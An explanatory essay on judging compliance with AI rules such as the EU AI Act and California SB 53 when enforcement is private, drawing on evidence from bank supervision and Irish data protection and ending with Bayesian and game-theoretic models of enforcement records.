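# How to tell whether AI rules are obeyed when enforcement is not public

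## Which AI rules are in force, and which parts of their enforcement are confidential

Governments began to write rules for advanced AI in earnest in 2023, first as voluntary pledges by companies and then as laws with penalties. Companies that build or use AI now face binding rules in the European Union, several American states and New York City. Regulators enforce these rules partly in public, through fines, orders and lawsuits, and partly in private, through meetings, confidential questions and warnings. Outsiders checking whether a company obeys a rule usually see only the public part.

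Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the reason. A company that releases a required safety report complies whether it fears a fine or would have released the report anyway. Formal enforcement is an official act under a legal power, such as a fine, an order or a lawsuit. Informal enforcement is pressure without an official public act, such as a warning in a meeting or a fix that the regulator and the company agree on privately. The enforcement record is the public list of a regulator's formal actions, along with the databases that others build from it. Neither quiet compliance nor a violation that nobody pursues appears in that record.

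### The rules and their penalties

The earliest rules for the most capable models are company pledges, not law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged at the White House to test their models before release and to share information about risks. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry texts published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories and suggests that the undemanding terms reflect negotiation with the firms in the weeks before the summit. No regulator supervises either set of pledges. A company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation, though a consumer-protection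 agency might treat a false public promise as deception.

Legislators then wrote much the same content into law. CSIS found that all nine texts contain the same four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Office,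 which is part of the Commission, supervises providers.

Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses a corrective measure or denies access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a 1% maximum for information and access failures, but Article 101 does not set a lower ceiling for them. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

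California's law is narrower and its fines are far smaller. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a transparency report with each new model. The report may form part of a model card, the document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the state does not prescribe the framework's standards or methods, but a company must keep to the ones it writes down.

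Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, must post a summary of the results, and must notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

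### From advice to fines

Regulators usually publish guidance and answer questions first, then ask for information, then warn the company, then agree on a correction with it, and only then open a case that can end in a penalty or a ban. Scholars of regulation draw this order as a pyramid because fewer cases reach each higher step.

The EU follows this pattern closely. Its first step is what the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, describes them as "a first tool of choice". The Commission expects to intensify the dialogues now that it has formal powers, which it reserves for cases where the dialogues "are not sufficient".

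The first formal step is a request for information, which the Commission may send to a provider under *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies by 26 August 2026. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*, with access that may extend to source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to make changes or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

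Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, a private negotiation with the provider that can also end the matter. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix a problem, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. If the Commission released the resulting decision, readers would learn what the company had promised but might not learn whether it had broken the rules.

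Imposing a fine takes many more steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for opening proceedings, sending the company preliminary findings, allowing it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and giving its outside lawyers access to the file. The Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can use its other powers, such as questioning a company and testing its models, without opening proceedings.

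Most cases end at the lower steps of enforcement, partly because each step up takes more staff and stronger evidence. The AI Office has few people to spare. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The company also has reason to settle early, while the matter is private, no fine has been imposed, and a correction costs little. The regulator generally wants the conduct to change, and a phone call can achieve that months or years before a decision would.

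The Commission also has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access to a model or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and court proceedings can extend that limit. A breach that ended in autumn 2026 could therefore lead to a first fine in 2036.

California has fewer steps written into law. The Attorney General can sue. The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' confidential reports and can review them and share them within government, but it cannot fine anyone. The statute does not mention letters, calls or meetings between a worried official and a developer. These are allowed, and neither side has to disclose them.

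### What outsiders can see

The table separates what the public can expect to find from what can stay between the regulator and the company.

| Rule | Open to the public | Can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider's summary of its training content | Dialogues, information requests, evaluations, requested measures, binding commitments, fining decisions |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and changes to them, transparency reports, lawsuits by the Attorney General | Risk summaries on internal use, incident reports, employee reports |
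| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer's summary of its bias audit | The full audit, complaints, inquiries and warnings |
| White House and Seoul pledges | What each company chooses to release | Everything else |

The right-hand entry for the EU is long because the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not require enforcement steps to be published, and the procedure rules of July 2026 did not add such a requirement. For fines, Article 101 provides only that the Commission informs the AI Board, a committee of member states, "as appropriate". The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is stricter. Its Article 80, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, requires the Commission to publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments and fines, including the parties' names and the main content.

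Publication can be slow even under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The decision's text first became public at the end of January 2026, when a US House of Representatives committee released it, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The Commission published its own version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Fabbri adds that the Commission presumes the evidence it gathers, including its requests for information, to be non-public.

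Under the AI Act the Commission can choose whether to publish, so an outsider cannot infer anything about a case from the Commission's silence. The procedure rules protect documents only to the extent that they contain business secrets or other confidential information. The Commission may release even contested material where an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company a week to object.

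California law keeps several kinds of AI safety report confidential. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see state documents. Incident reports and employees' reports of dangers or violations are also exempt. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the change to confidentiality among those that addressed opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum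 penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with combined figures and no company names. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the report as a published summary, but the statute itself requires the office to send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

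The report may also be thin because few events count as a critical safety incident. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, unless the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a lower bar for reporting, and warn that less reporting may make it harder for governments to deal with later harms. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether the law covers a given model, because that depends on how much computing power was used to train it. The Legislature evidently saw this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify whether they apply.

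### Why regulators keep these exchanges private, and the cost

*Article 78* of the AI Act is the EU's legal basis for secrecy. It requires officials to protect trade secrets (including source code), public and national security, the conduct of legal proceedings, and the effectiveness of their own inspections. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. California's legislators were more specific, writing in the bill that publishing details from incident reports, employee reports or internal risk assessments could endanger people or hinder officials dealing with an incident.

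Confidentiality also helps regulators get candid answers, because a company that expects its answers to be published will let its lawyers write them and will volunteer less. It is fairer too, since news of an inquiry can hurt a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. Sometimes regulators also keep information from the company itself. When the Commission tests a model, it may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators do.

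Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that complainants need protection too. A firm that builds its product on another company's model can lose access to that model, or have to pay more for it, if it complains. Uuk therefore asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default.

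In the same comments, Uuk objected that the draft had no provision for publishing evaluation results, decisions or the status of proceedings. Uuk argued that without one, civil society, the media and the European Parliament could hardly oversee the Commission's work, and proposed publishing a summary of each finished evaluation with trade secrets removed. The final rules require outside evaluators to declare their interests, which addresses another gap Uuk had raised, but contain nothing on publication. Uuk's proposal would answer much of the case for confidentiality, since concerns about trade secrets, candour and fairness are strongest while an inquiry is open.

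Fabbri doubts that trade secrets explain the Commission's secrecy and suspects that it comes from the traditions of competition enforcement. Researchers without inside information could in principle have reproduced most of the findings against X, for instance by timing how long its advertising database took to respond. This argument is persuasive for a website that anyone can visit, but less so for the AI Act, where the evidence may include a developer's internal test results or the model's source code.

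Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, which leaves enforcement to "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". That is a fair description of the statute, although the Attorney General also has broader investigative powers outside it.

Secrecy may also weaken general deterrence, which is the effect that enforcement, or the threat of it, has on companies that were not targeted. Christoph argues that large platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings against others. Christoph gives no measurements, and the platforms had other reasons to adjust, but the mechanism is plausible. A private warning can correct the company that receives it, but its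 competitors will change their behaviour only if they hear about it, perhaps from a shared law firm or the trade press.

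## How much enforcement stays out of public records: evidence from banking and data protection

Nobody outside government has counted the private warnings that AI companies receive, and the rules are too new to have a long record. Banking and data protection have longer histories, and both have figures on enforcement that the public did not see. The banking figures come from confidential files and from documents that revealed secret orders years later. The data protection figures come from the Irish regulator, which publishes how many complaints it settles without a decision.

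### Confidential actions against US banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. Its examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (soundest) to 5 (in danger of failing). When they find a problem, the FDIC usually starts with an informal action. This may be a board resolution, in which the bank's directors write down what they will fix and by when, or a memorandum of understanding, which the FDIC drafts and every director signs. Courts cannot enforce either document, and the FDIC keeps both confidential. If the problem persists, the FDIC can issue a formal order, which courts can enforce and which it has had to publish since 1989. The process normally takes about two years, though the FDIC may go straight to a formal order if a bank is badly weakened.

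Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2017), in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management*, were the first to measure how informal actions affect US banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Three of the four worked at the FDIC and could use the agency's confidential data. Their sample covers about 5,200 banks a year from 1996 to 2014, more than half of all US banks but only about 18% of the industry's assets. They looked at actions prompted by worries about capital.

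Their yearly counts add up to 10,963 informal actions and 970 formal ones, or about 11 to 1. That ratio overstates the amount of hidden enforcement, because about three quarters of the informal actions were rating downgrades, which are serious but do not by themselves require the bank to do anything. Without downgrades, about 2,670 informal actions remain, a little under three for each formal one. The mix also changed with the state of the economy.

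| Period | Board resolutions, memoranda and similar | Rating downgrades | Formal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2007, before the crisis | about 810 | about 5,420 | 191 |
| 2008–2010, crisis | about 1,230 | about 630 | 602 |
| 2011–2014, after the crisis | about 630 | about 2,240 | 177 |

Before the crisis there were about four resolutions or memoranda for every formal action, and during it there were about two. Because this ratio changed, an outsider could not have estimated the number of hidden actions by multiplying the number of public ones by a constant.

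In 2010, published orders also covered most of the enforcement against the worst-rated banks but almost none of it against banks with middling ratings. Of the banks rated 3, which means moderate to severe weaknesses, 73% were under some enforcement action, but fewer than 2% were under a formal one. Among banks rated 4 or 5, 77% were under some action and 67% under a formal one.

Fissel and colleagues then asked whether the pressure changed what banks did. They first estimated the capital ratio (capital as a share of assets) that each bank would have chosen for itself, given its size, deposits and loans. A bank does not jump to that target at once. It closes part of the gap each year, so that

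change in ratio = speed × (target ratio − current ratio).

If supervision works, a bank under an action should shed capital more slowly when it has more than it wants, and build it up faster when it has less than it wants.

Before the crisis, banks above their target shed capital more slowly after a downgrade, and a downgrade to 4 or 5 had more than four times the effect of a downgrade to 3. Neither resolutions and memoranda nor formal orders had a statistically significant effect of their own. During the crisis, the effect appeared among banks below their target, which rebuilt capital faster after a downgrade. Resolutions and memoranda also sped up rebuilding, but by much less. From 2011 to 2014, most estimates were statistically insignificant, and their signs were mixed.

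The paper's summary describes formal actions as a much more effective tool during the crisis, but none of the formal-action estimates in the detailed crisis regressions is significant. The paper better supports the claim that a study using only public orders will overstate their effect, since private pressure has usually come first. It is also hard to separate the effect of a downgrade from that of the trouble that caused it, because managers of a failing bank have their own reasons to hold on to capital. But depositors and investors cannot have been reacting to the downgrade itself, because banks are not allowed to reveal their ratings. On balance, the study is decent evidence that companies sometimes change their behavior under pressure the public never hears about, but weak evidence of how large the change is.

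### What happened when bank orders became public

US regulators could issue formal orders against banks from 1966, but for more than two decades they did not have to publish them. The FDIC proposed publishing its orders in 1985. It received 768 comment letters, 57 of them in favour, and banks warned of runs by frightened depositors. Congress made publication compulsory in August 1989, during a wave of bank failures.

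The change offers a rare chance to see how regulators behave when the public can watch them, but only if someone can find the older, secret orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, requested them from the FDIC and the National Archives under freedom of information law, without success. However, the 1989 law also required regulators to publish the termination of an order. If a regulator lifted a 1987 order in 1991, for example, the termination document gave the bank's name, the type of order and the date of issue. Kleymenova and Tomy found 193 such documents in a commercial database and another 20 orders on regulators' websites.

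This method misses any order that a regulator both issued and lifted before August 1989. Kleymenova and Tomy therefore went back only four years, reasoning that orders take two to four years on average to resolve. This reduces the problem, but if half of all orders end within two to three years, many from 1985 and 1986 must have ended before the law passed and are missing from the data. The missing orders make enforcement before the law look less frequent than it was, which exaggerates the later rise. For the final version of the study, Kleymenova and Tomy also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives, according to *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, a summary from Tomy's business school, Chicago Booth.

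The 2019 draft estimated that, among banks with similar finances, a bank was five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public. Regulators also relied more on publicly available figures. In the draft, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank at the 25th percentile before the law, and 1.81 times as likely afterwards. The later version gives 1.48 and 1.75, a smaller shift in the same direction. The change was sharper for capital. In the draft, strongly capitalised banks were about as likely as weakly capitalised ones to receive an order before 1989, and only 0.55 times as likely afterwards.

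The published version, *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), confirms that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner. It also finds that the orders contained more boilerplate, were 46% longer on average, and took another 5.5 years of education to understand.

The 1989 law that made orders public also gave regulators more resources and allowed heavier penalties, and more than 100 insured banks a year were failing between 1985 and 1992. These conditions could also explain the rise in orders. Kleymenova and Tomy controlled for each bank's distance from the regulator's field office and for how lenient its state regulator tended to be, and they repeated the analysis using 1994 to 1998 as the period after the law. The rise remained, though they concede in the draft that they cannot fully rule out the extra resources as a cause. Their best evidence is that, after the law,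 regulators were 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with higher news circulation and stepped in 31% faster there. The new powers applied nationwide, so they do not easily explain a difference between counties.

The number of enforcement cases on record can change even when banks' conduct does not. If the same number of banks fell short every year but regulators became five times as likely to issue an order, the record would show five times as many cases, and a reader who took it as a measure of conduct would conclude that banks had become much worse. The count could also fall. Kleymenova and Tomy point out that a regulator under scrutiny might avoid contentious cases for fear of lawsuits, although US bank regulators did the opposite.

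Regulators' greater reliance on public signals is a subtler problem. If they mostly pursue what outsiders can already see, their cases add less to what outsiders know, and a violation visible only in internal files is less likely than before to lead to a published order. An analyst who notices a warning sign and then finds an enforcement action about it may be counting the same evidence twice.

Publication rules can also affect the form a case takes. The 1989 law covered cease-and-desist orders but not written agreements, another kind of formal action. *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999) explains that a bank could therefore stay out of the public record by negotiating for a written agreement, until Congress closed the gap in November 1990. The EU's AI Act leaves room for a similar gap. If the Commission published its fines but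 not the binding commitments it accepts, companies would have a strong reason to prefer the commitments.

Banks had good reason to avoid publicity. Jordan and colleagues studied 35 listed bank groups and found that share prices fell by about 5% over the three days around the news of a formal action. Prices fell most where investors had not yet noticed serious trouble, which suggests that investors learned something new from the orders. Deposits declined only slightly, and there were no runs. Over a longer period, Kleymenova and Tomy found that banks under public orders improved their capital ratios but failed nearly nine months earlier than banks under secret ones, as uninsured depositors withdrew their money.

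### Settled complaints in Irish data protection

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok, Microsoft and other companies with their European headquarters in the country. People elsewhere in Europe can complain to their own national regulator, which passes the complaint to the Irish commission. The commission can then investigate and reach a decision, or it can broker an "amicable resolution", which closes the complaint without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

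In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled about 27 cross-border complaints for each one that ended in a decision. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 208 cross-border complaints concluded during the year, of which 163 ended in an amicable resolution. The regulator rejected or dismissed another 34. Only six ended in a decision, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson. Including its own inquiries and purely Irish cases, the regulator issued ten final decisions in 2025 and imposed €530.8 million in fines, nearly all of it in a single fine on TikTok.

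These settlements are less secret than a bank's memorandum of understanding, although readers cannot get a finding from a settled case. The Irish regulator publishes the totals, and details of the cases appear on the website of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together.

Critics think the Irish regulator settles cases it should decide. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) calculated in its *2023 DPA report* (2023) that amicable resolution had ended 83% of cross-border complaints, and that 87% of such complaints concerned the same eight large companies. ICCL argued that settling with repeat offenders, or over matters likely to affect many people, breaches European regulators' agreed guidelines on settlement. It also found that the European board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations and demanded tougher action,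 according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023).

In 2024 a Norwegian complained that Meta kept using personal data for targeted advertising after the complainant had objected. In April 2026 the Irish regulator asked the complainant to consider treating the matter as amicably resolved, based on a statement from Meta. The complainant refused. Ekō, the campaign group behind the complaint, argues in *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* (2026) that the guidelines rule out settlement for practices like this one, which affect users across Europe.

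The regulator responds that it settles complaints "in the interests of the complainant". Its annual report says settlement is often the best outcome when the matter poses no risk to the person or when the complaint came from a misunderstanding. The subjects of the complaints partly support this. Of all the GDPR complaints the regulator received in 2025, 42% were about people's requests to see their own data, and it says most of these grew out of something else, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service. Settling makes sense when a company replied late to one person, but not when someone objects to how a company runs its advertising, because the settlement helps that person and leaves the practice in place. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of complaint, so they cannot show who is right, and 163 settlements do not necessarily mean 163 violations.

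Private pressure can also work quickly on a serious matter. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from phones in Ireland. Within about three months, the regulator had identified the company, questioned it in detail by letter, and got it to voluntarily stop processing Irish users' location data while the investigation continued. At the end of the year the investigation was still open, with no decision or fine, and the regulator's account does not name the company.

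### How far the comparison with AI goes

A bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, examiners inspect it on site, and the largest US banks have examiners working there all year. Most informal actions against banks begin with something an examiner found. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, and AI companies mostly have no government examiners on their premises. A regulator of AI companies must hear of a problem through a document, an incident report, an employee or a complaint before it can give a private warning. Of the violations missing from the public record, a larger share is therefore probably unknown to government in AI than in banking.

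The banking evidence shows that private pressure can change behaviour, but this effect depends on the regulator's formal powers. A bank that ignores a memorandum of understanding faces a public order, and one that violates the order can face fines or lose its deposit insurance. The European Commission also has strong powers it can use if informal pressure fails. California's maximum penalty per violation, however, is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Informal pressure from the Commission should therefore have more effect than informal pressure from California, leaving aside the damage that a lawsuit could do to a company's reputation.

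Analysts also can't apply these ratios to AI. The FDIC sample had 5,200 banks a year, but there are perhaps a few dozen frontier developers, so a handful of cases would greatly change any ratio for AI. Where a regulator has taken no formal action, multiplying by three or by 27 still gives zero. Fissel and colleagues could measure an effect only because every bank reports its capital in the same form on the same schedule. AI companies choose their own safety tests and thresholds, which rules out a similar study for now.

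In some ways data protection is a closer match for AI than banking is. The Irish regulator does not license the companies it supervises and depends heavily on complaints, and some of those companies also build AI. It already deals with AI training under the GDPR, and in April 2025 it announced an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train its models. But the GDPR gives people rights against companies, such as the right to see or delete their data, and these lead to thousands of complaints a year. The duties that the AI Act and SB 53 place on developers, such as assessing severe risks, give users little to complain about on their own behalf. Most of the 163 settlements have no counterpart in AI, but the location data case does, because a regulator acted on outside reporting and got a company to stop without issuing a ruling.

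Experience in data protection also suggests that changes in the number of incidents reported in California will be hard to interpret. Under the GDPR, organisations must notify the regulator of data breaches that put people at risk. The Irish regulator received 6,521 valid notifications in 2025, 16% fewer than the year before. It could not say whether organisations had become more careful or had decided that more of their breaches fell below the reporting threshold, and it has begun checking the internal breach records that organisations must keep. Outsiders will see at most combined figures from California, so they will find it even harder than the Irish regulator to explain a rise or a fall.

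## Why an empty enforcement record says little, and how to weigh other evidence

An empty violation record for an AI rule is as hard to interpret as the fall in Irish breach notifications, because it has at least five possible explanations. Outsiders can tell these apart only by looking for evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

### Five explanations

A company may comply with a rule because the rule exists, or it may have done the same thing anyway. In the first case, it may fear a fine, have received a private warning or have lawyers who treat any law as binding. The pressure may also come from a fine against another company. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines for water pollution reduced violations at the fined firm and at other firms under the same regulator. In the second case, the company complies because customers expect it or because it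 suits the business, and the rule has not changed what it does.

A company may also comply only on paper, producing the required documents without changing its conduct. Polluters have similarly made their plants look cleaner than they were. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of enforcement research, describes "sanitized areas", clean parts of a plant that serve no purpose in production but make an inspector less likely to sample a dirty part.

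A company avoids a rule when it arranges its affairs so that the rule does not apply, or rewrites the promise that the rule would hold it to. This can be legal. Heyes cites evidence that large US corporations put their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets, which limited what courts could collect. Under SB 53, a developer could train a model with computing power just below the threshold, or loosen the safety framework that the law obliges it to follow. Finally, a company may ignore the rule without the regulator noticing or acting in public.

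| Explanation | What an outsider should see that the other explanations make unlikely |
|---|---|
| Obeyed under pressure | Conduct changes soon after the rule or the regulator's powers begin, and goes about as far as the rule requires |
| Done anyway | The same conduct before anyone proposed the rule, and in countries or products it does not cover |
| Met only on paper | Documents in order, but product tests or staff accounts that contradict them |
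| Avoided | A product just outside the rule's scope, or a promise loosened shortly before it would have bound the company |
| Ignored | Missing documents, missed deadlines and unchanged conduct |

Much of the evidence an outsider finds will fit more than one row. A company that publishes a safety document the week a law takes effect may be obeying under pressure or meeting the rule only on paper. A company can also treat two duties in the same law differently, so an outsider has to assess each duty separately.

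### What the absence of cases can hide

Heyes warns that "compliant" is almost always the default label in official pollution statistics and means only that the agency has not shown a violation. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Controlling Major Air Pollution Sources* (1979), an audit for the US Congress, gives an idea of how many violators the label can cover. In Illinois, 321 major air pollution sources were not in final compliance at the end of the 1977 fiscal year, and the authorities had never taken enforcement action against about half of them.

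GAO's *Air Pollution* (1990) found that emission monitors, which measure what a plant releases, were ten times as likely as on-site inspections to detect violations. It also found that regulators imposed no cash penalty in more than half of the significant cases at major sources. A plant could therefore break the limits without an inspector noticing, or be caught and pay no penalty.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

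A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. The analyst multiplies the odds between the two explanations by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost where they were.

Suppose nobody has taken public action against a company, and the analyst starts with three equally likely explanations: the company obeys the rule under pressure, it would have behaved the same way without the rule, or it ignores the rule. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies. A company that would have behaved well anyway almost never attracts a case, so its chance of a clean record is 0.98. A company that obeys under pressure may have needed a public case first,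 so its chance is 0.90. A company that ignores the rule still has a 0.80 chance, because the regulator may not notice or may handle the matter privately.

To update all three probabilities at once, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, then divides each result by the sum of all three. The equal starting probabilities cancel out, so the probability that the company is obeying under pressure is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 + 0.80), or about 34%.

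Suppose the analyst also learns that the company changed its practice just after the regulator's enforcement powers began. This timing is likely if the company was obeying under pressure (0.60), but not certain, because some companies act as soon as a duty applies, which in the EU was a year before the Commission could enforce it. It is unlikely if the company would have done the same anyway (0.10), since the timing would then be a coincidence, and very unlikely if the company ignores the rule (0.05).

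| Explanation | Start | Chance of no public action | After no public action | Chance of a well-timed change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed under pressure | 33% | 0.90 | 34% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Done anyway | 33% | 0.98 | 37% | 0.10 | 14% |
| Ignored | 33% | 0.80 | 30% | 0.05 | 6% |

The clean record barely changes the starting figures, because its likelihood ratio between "obeyed under pressure" and "ignored" is only about 1.1. The change of practice has a ratio of about 12, so it shifts them a great deal.

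Changing the inputs one at a time shows which ones deserve the analyst's effort. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Input changed | Obeyed under pressure | Done anyway | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Chance of no public action if ignored: 0.50, not 0.80 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Starting figures of 10%, 45% and 45% | 47% | 38% | 16% |
| Chance of a well-timed change if done anyway: 0.30, not 0.10 | 62% | 34% | 5% |
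| Chance of a well-timed change if done anyway: 0.60, not 0.10 | 46% | 50% | 3% |
| The company did not change its practice | 18% | 44% | 38% |

Once the analyst knows that the company changed its practice, the regulator's vigilance hardly affects the analyst's conclusion. The likelihood that the company would have made the change without the rule matters far more. If competitors outside the rule's reach made the same change that month, the timing is weak evidence of pressure. Checking what those competitors did is therefore a better use of time than searching for fines.

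A clean record would be informative if the regulator caught most violators and named them. If a company that ignores the rule had a 0.20 chance of facing no public action, the clean record alone would cut the probability of "ignored" from 33% to 10%. The available evidence points to a much higher chance of no public action. It was about 0.50 for the Illinois polluters and about 0.98 for the banks with middling ratings that Fissel and colleagues studied, nearly all of which escaped a formal order. If the chance is 0.98 for "ignored", the clean record leaves all three explanations at about a third.

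An analyst can become overconfident by counting the same fact twice or by leaving out an explanation. If the company announces its change and a newspaper reports the announcement, counting the two as independent evidence will raise the probability of "obeyed under pressure" from 80% to 96%. As an example of an omitted explanation, a company that meets the rule only on paper would also publish something new when enforcement begins. If the analyst adds that explanation, and it starts with the same probability as "obeyed under pressure" and makes the evidence equally likely, each ends at 44%. Only evidence about the company's conduct, not its documents, can then distinguish them.

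### Why companies may comply when fines are rare and small

The starting figures of one third assume that the analyst knows nothing about how companies usually treat such rules. The standard economic model gives reason for pessimism. In it, a firm complies only if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, applied this reasoning to the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. A firm expecting the typical penalty for a first violation would have a financial incentive to comply only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 88%.

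Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, tried to explain why polluters seemed to comply more than the model predicts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied most of the time. Heyes gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut. In an average year the state recorded about 800 violations and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 cases, which is less than $6 per known violation.

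Harrington's answer was that regulators treat firms differently according to their record. Suppose compliance costs a firm $1,200 a year and the law caps the fine at $1,000. The firm would rather pay the fine every year than comply. Now suppose the regulator sorts firms into a lax group and a strict group. Each year it inspects 10% of the lax group, fines nobody, and moves violators into the strict group. It inspects half of the strict group, fines violators $1,000, and returns firms it finds in compliance to the lax group.

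A firm that keeps violating in the strict group pays $500 a year on average, indefinitely. A firm that complies pays $1,200 a year, but only for about two years on average, and then goes back to violating free of charge. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives a general formula for the highest yearly cost at which the firm still complies in the strict group. For these rules it simplifies to

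p₂K × [1 + βp₂ ÷ (1 − β(1 − p₁))],

where p₁ and p₂ are the inspection rates in the lax and strict groups, K is the fine, and β is the value the firm places on a dollar next year relative to a dollar now. With β at 0.9, the limit is about $1,680, well above the maximum fine. The firm therefore complies whenever it is in the strict group.

The regulator in this example never collects a fine, so its public record of penalties stays empty. But the firm is in the strict group only about one year in six, and it violates the rules in the other five. In Harrington's model, some compliance can exist without fines, but an empty record does not imply full compliance. Friesen also shows that sorting firms this way has no advantage when the regulator wants all of them to comply all the time.

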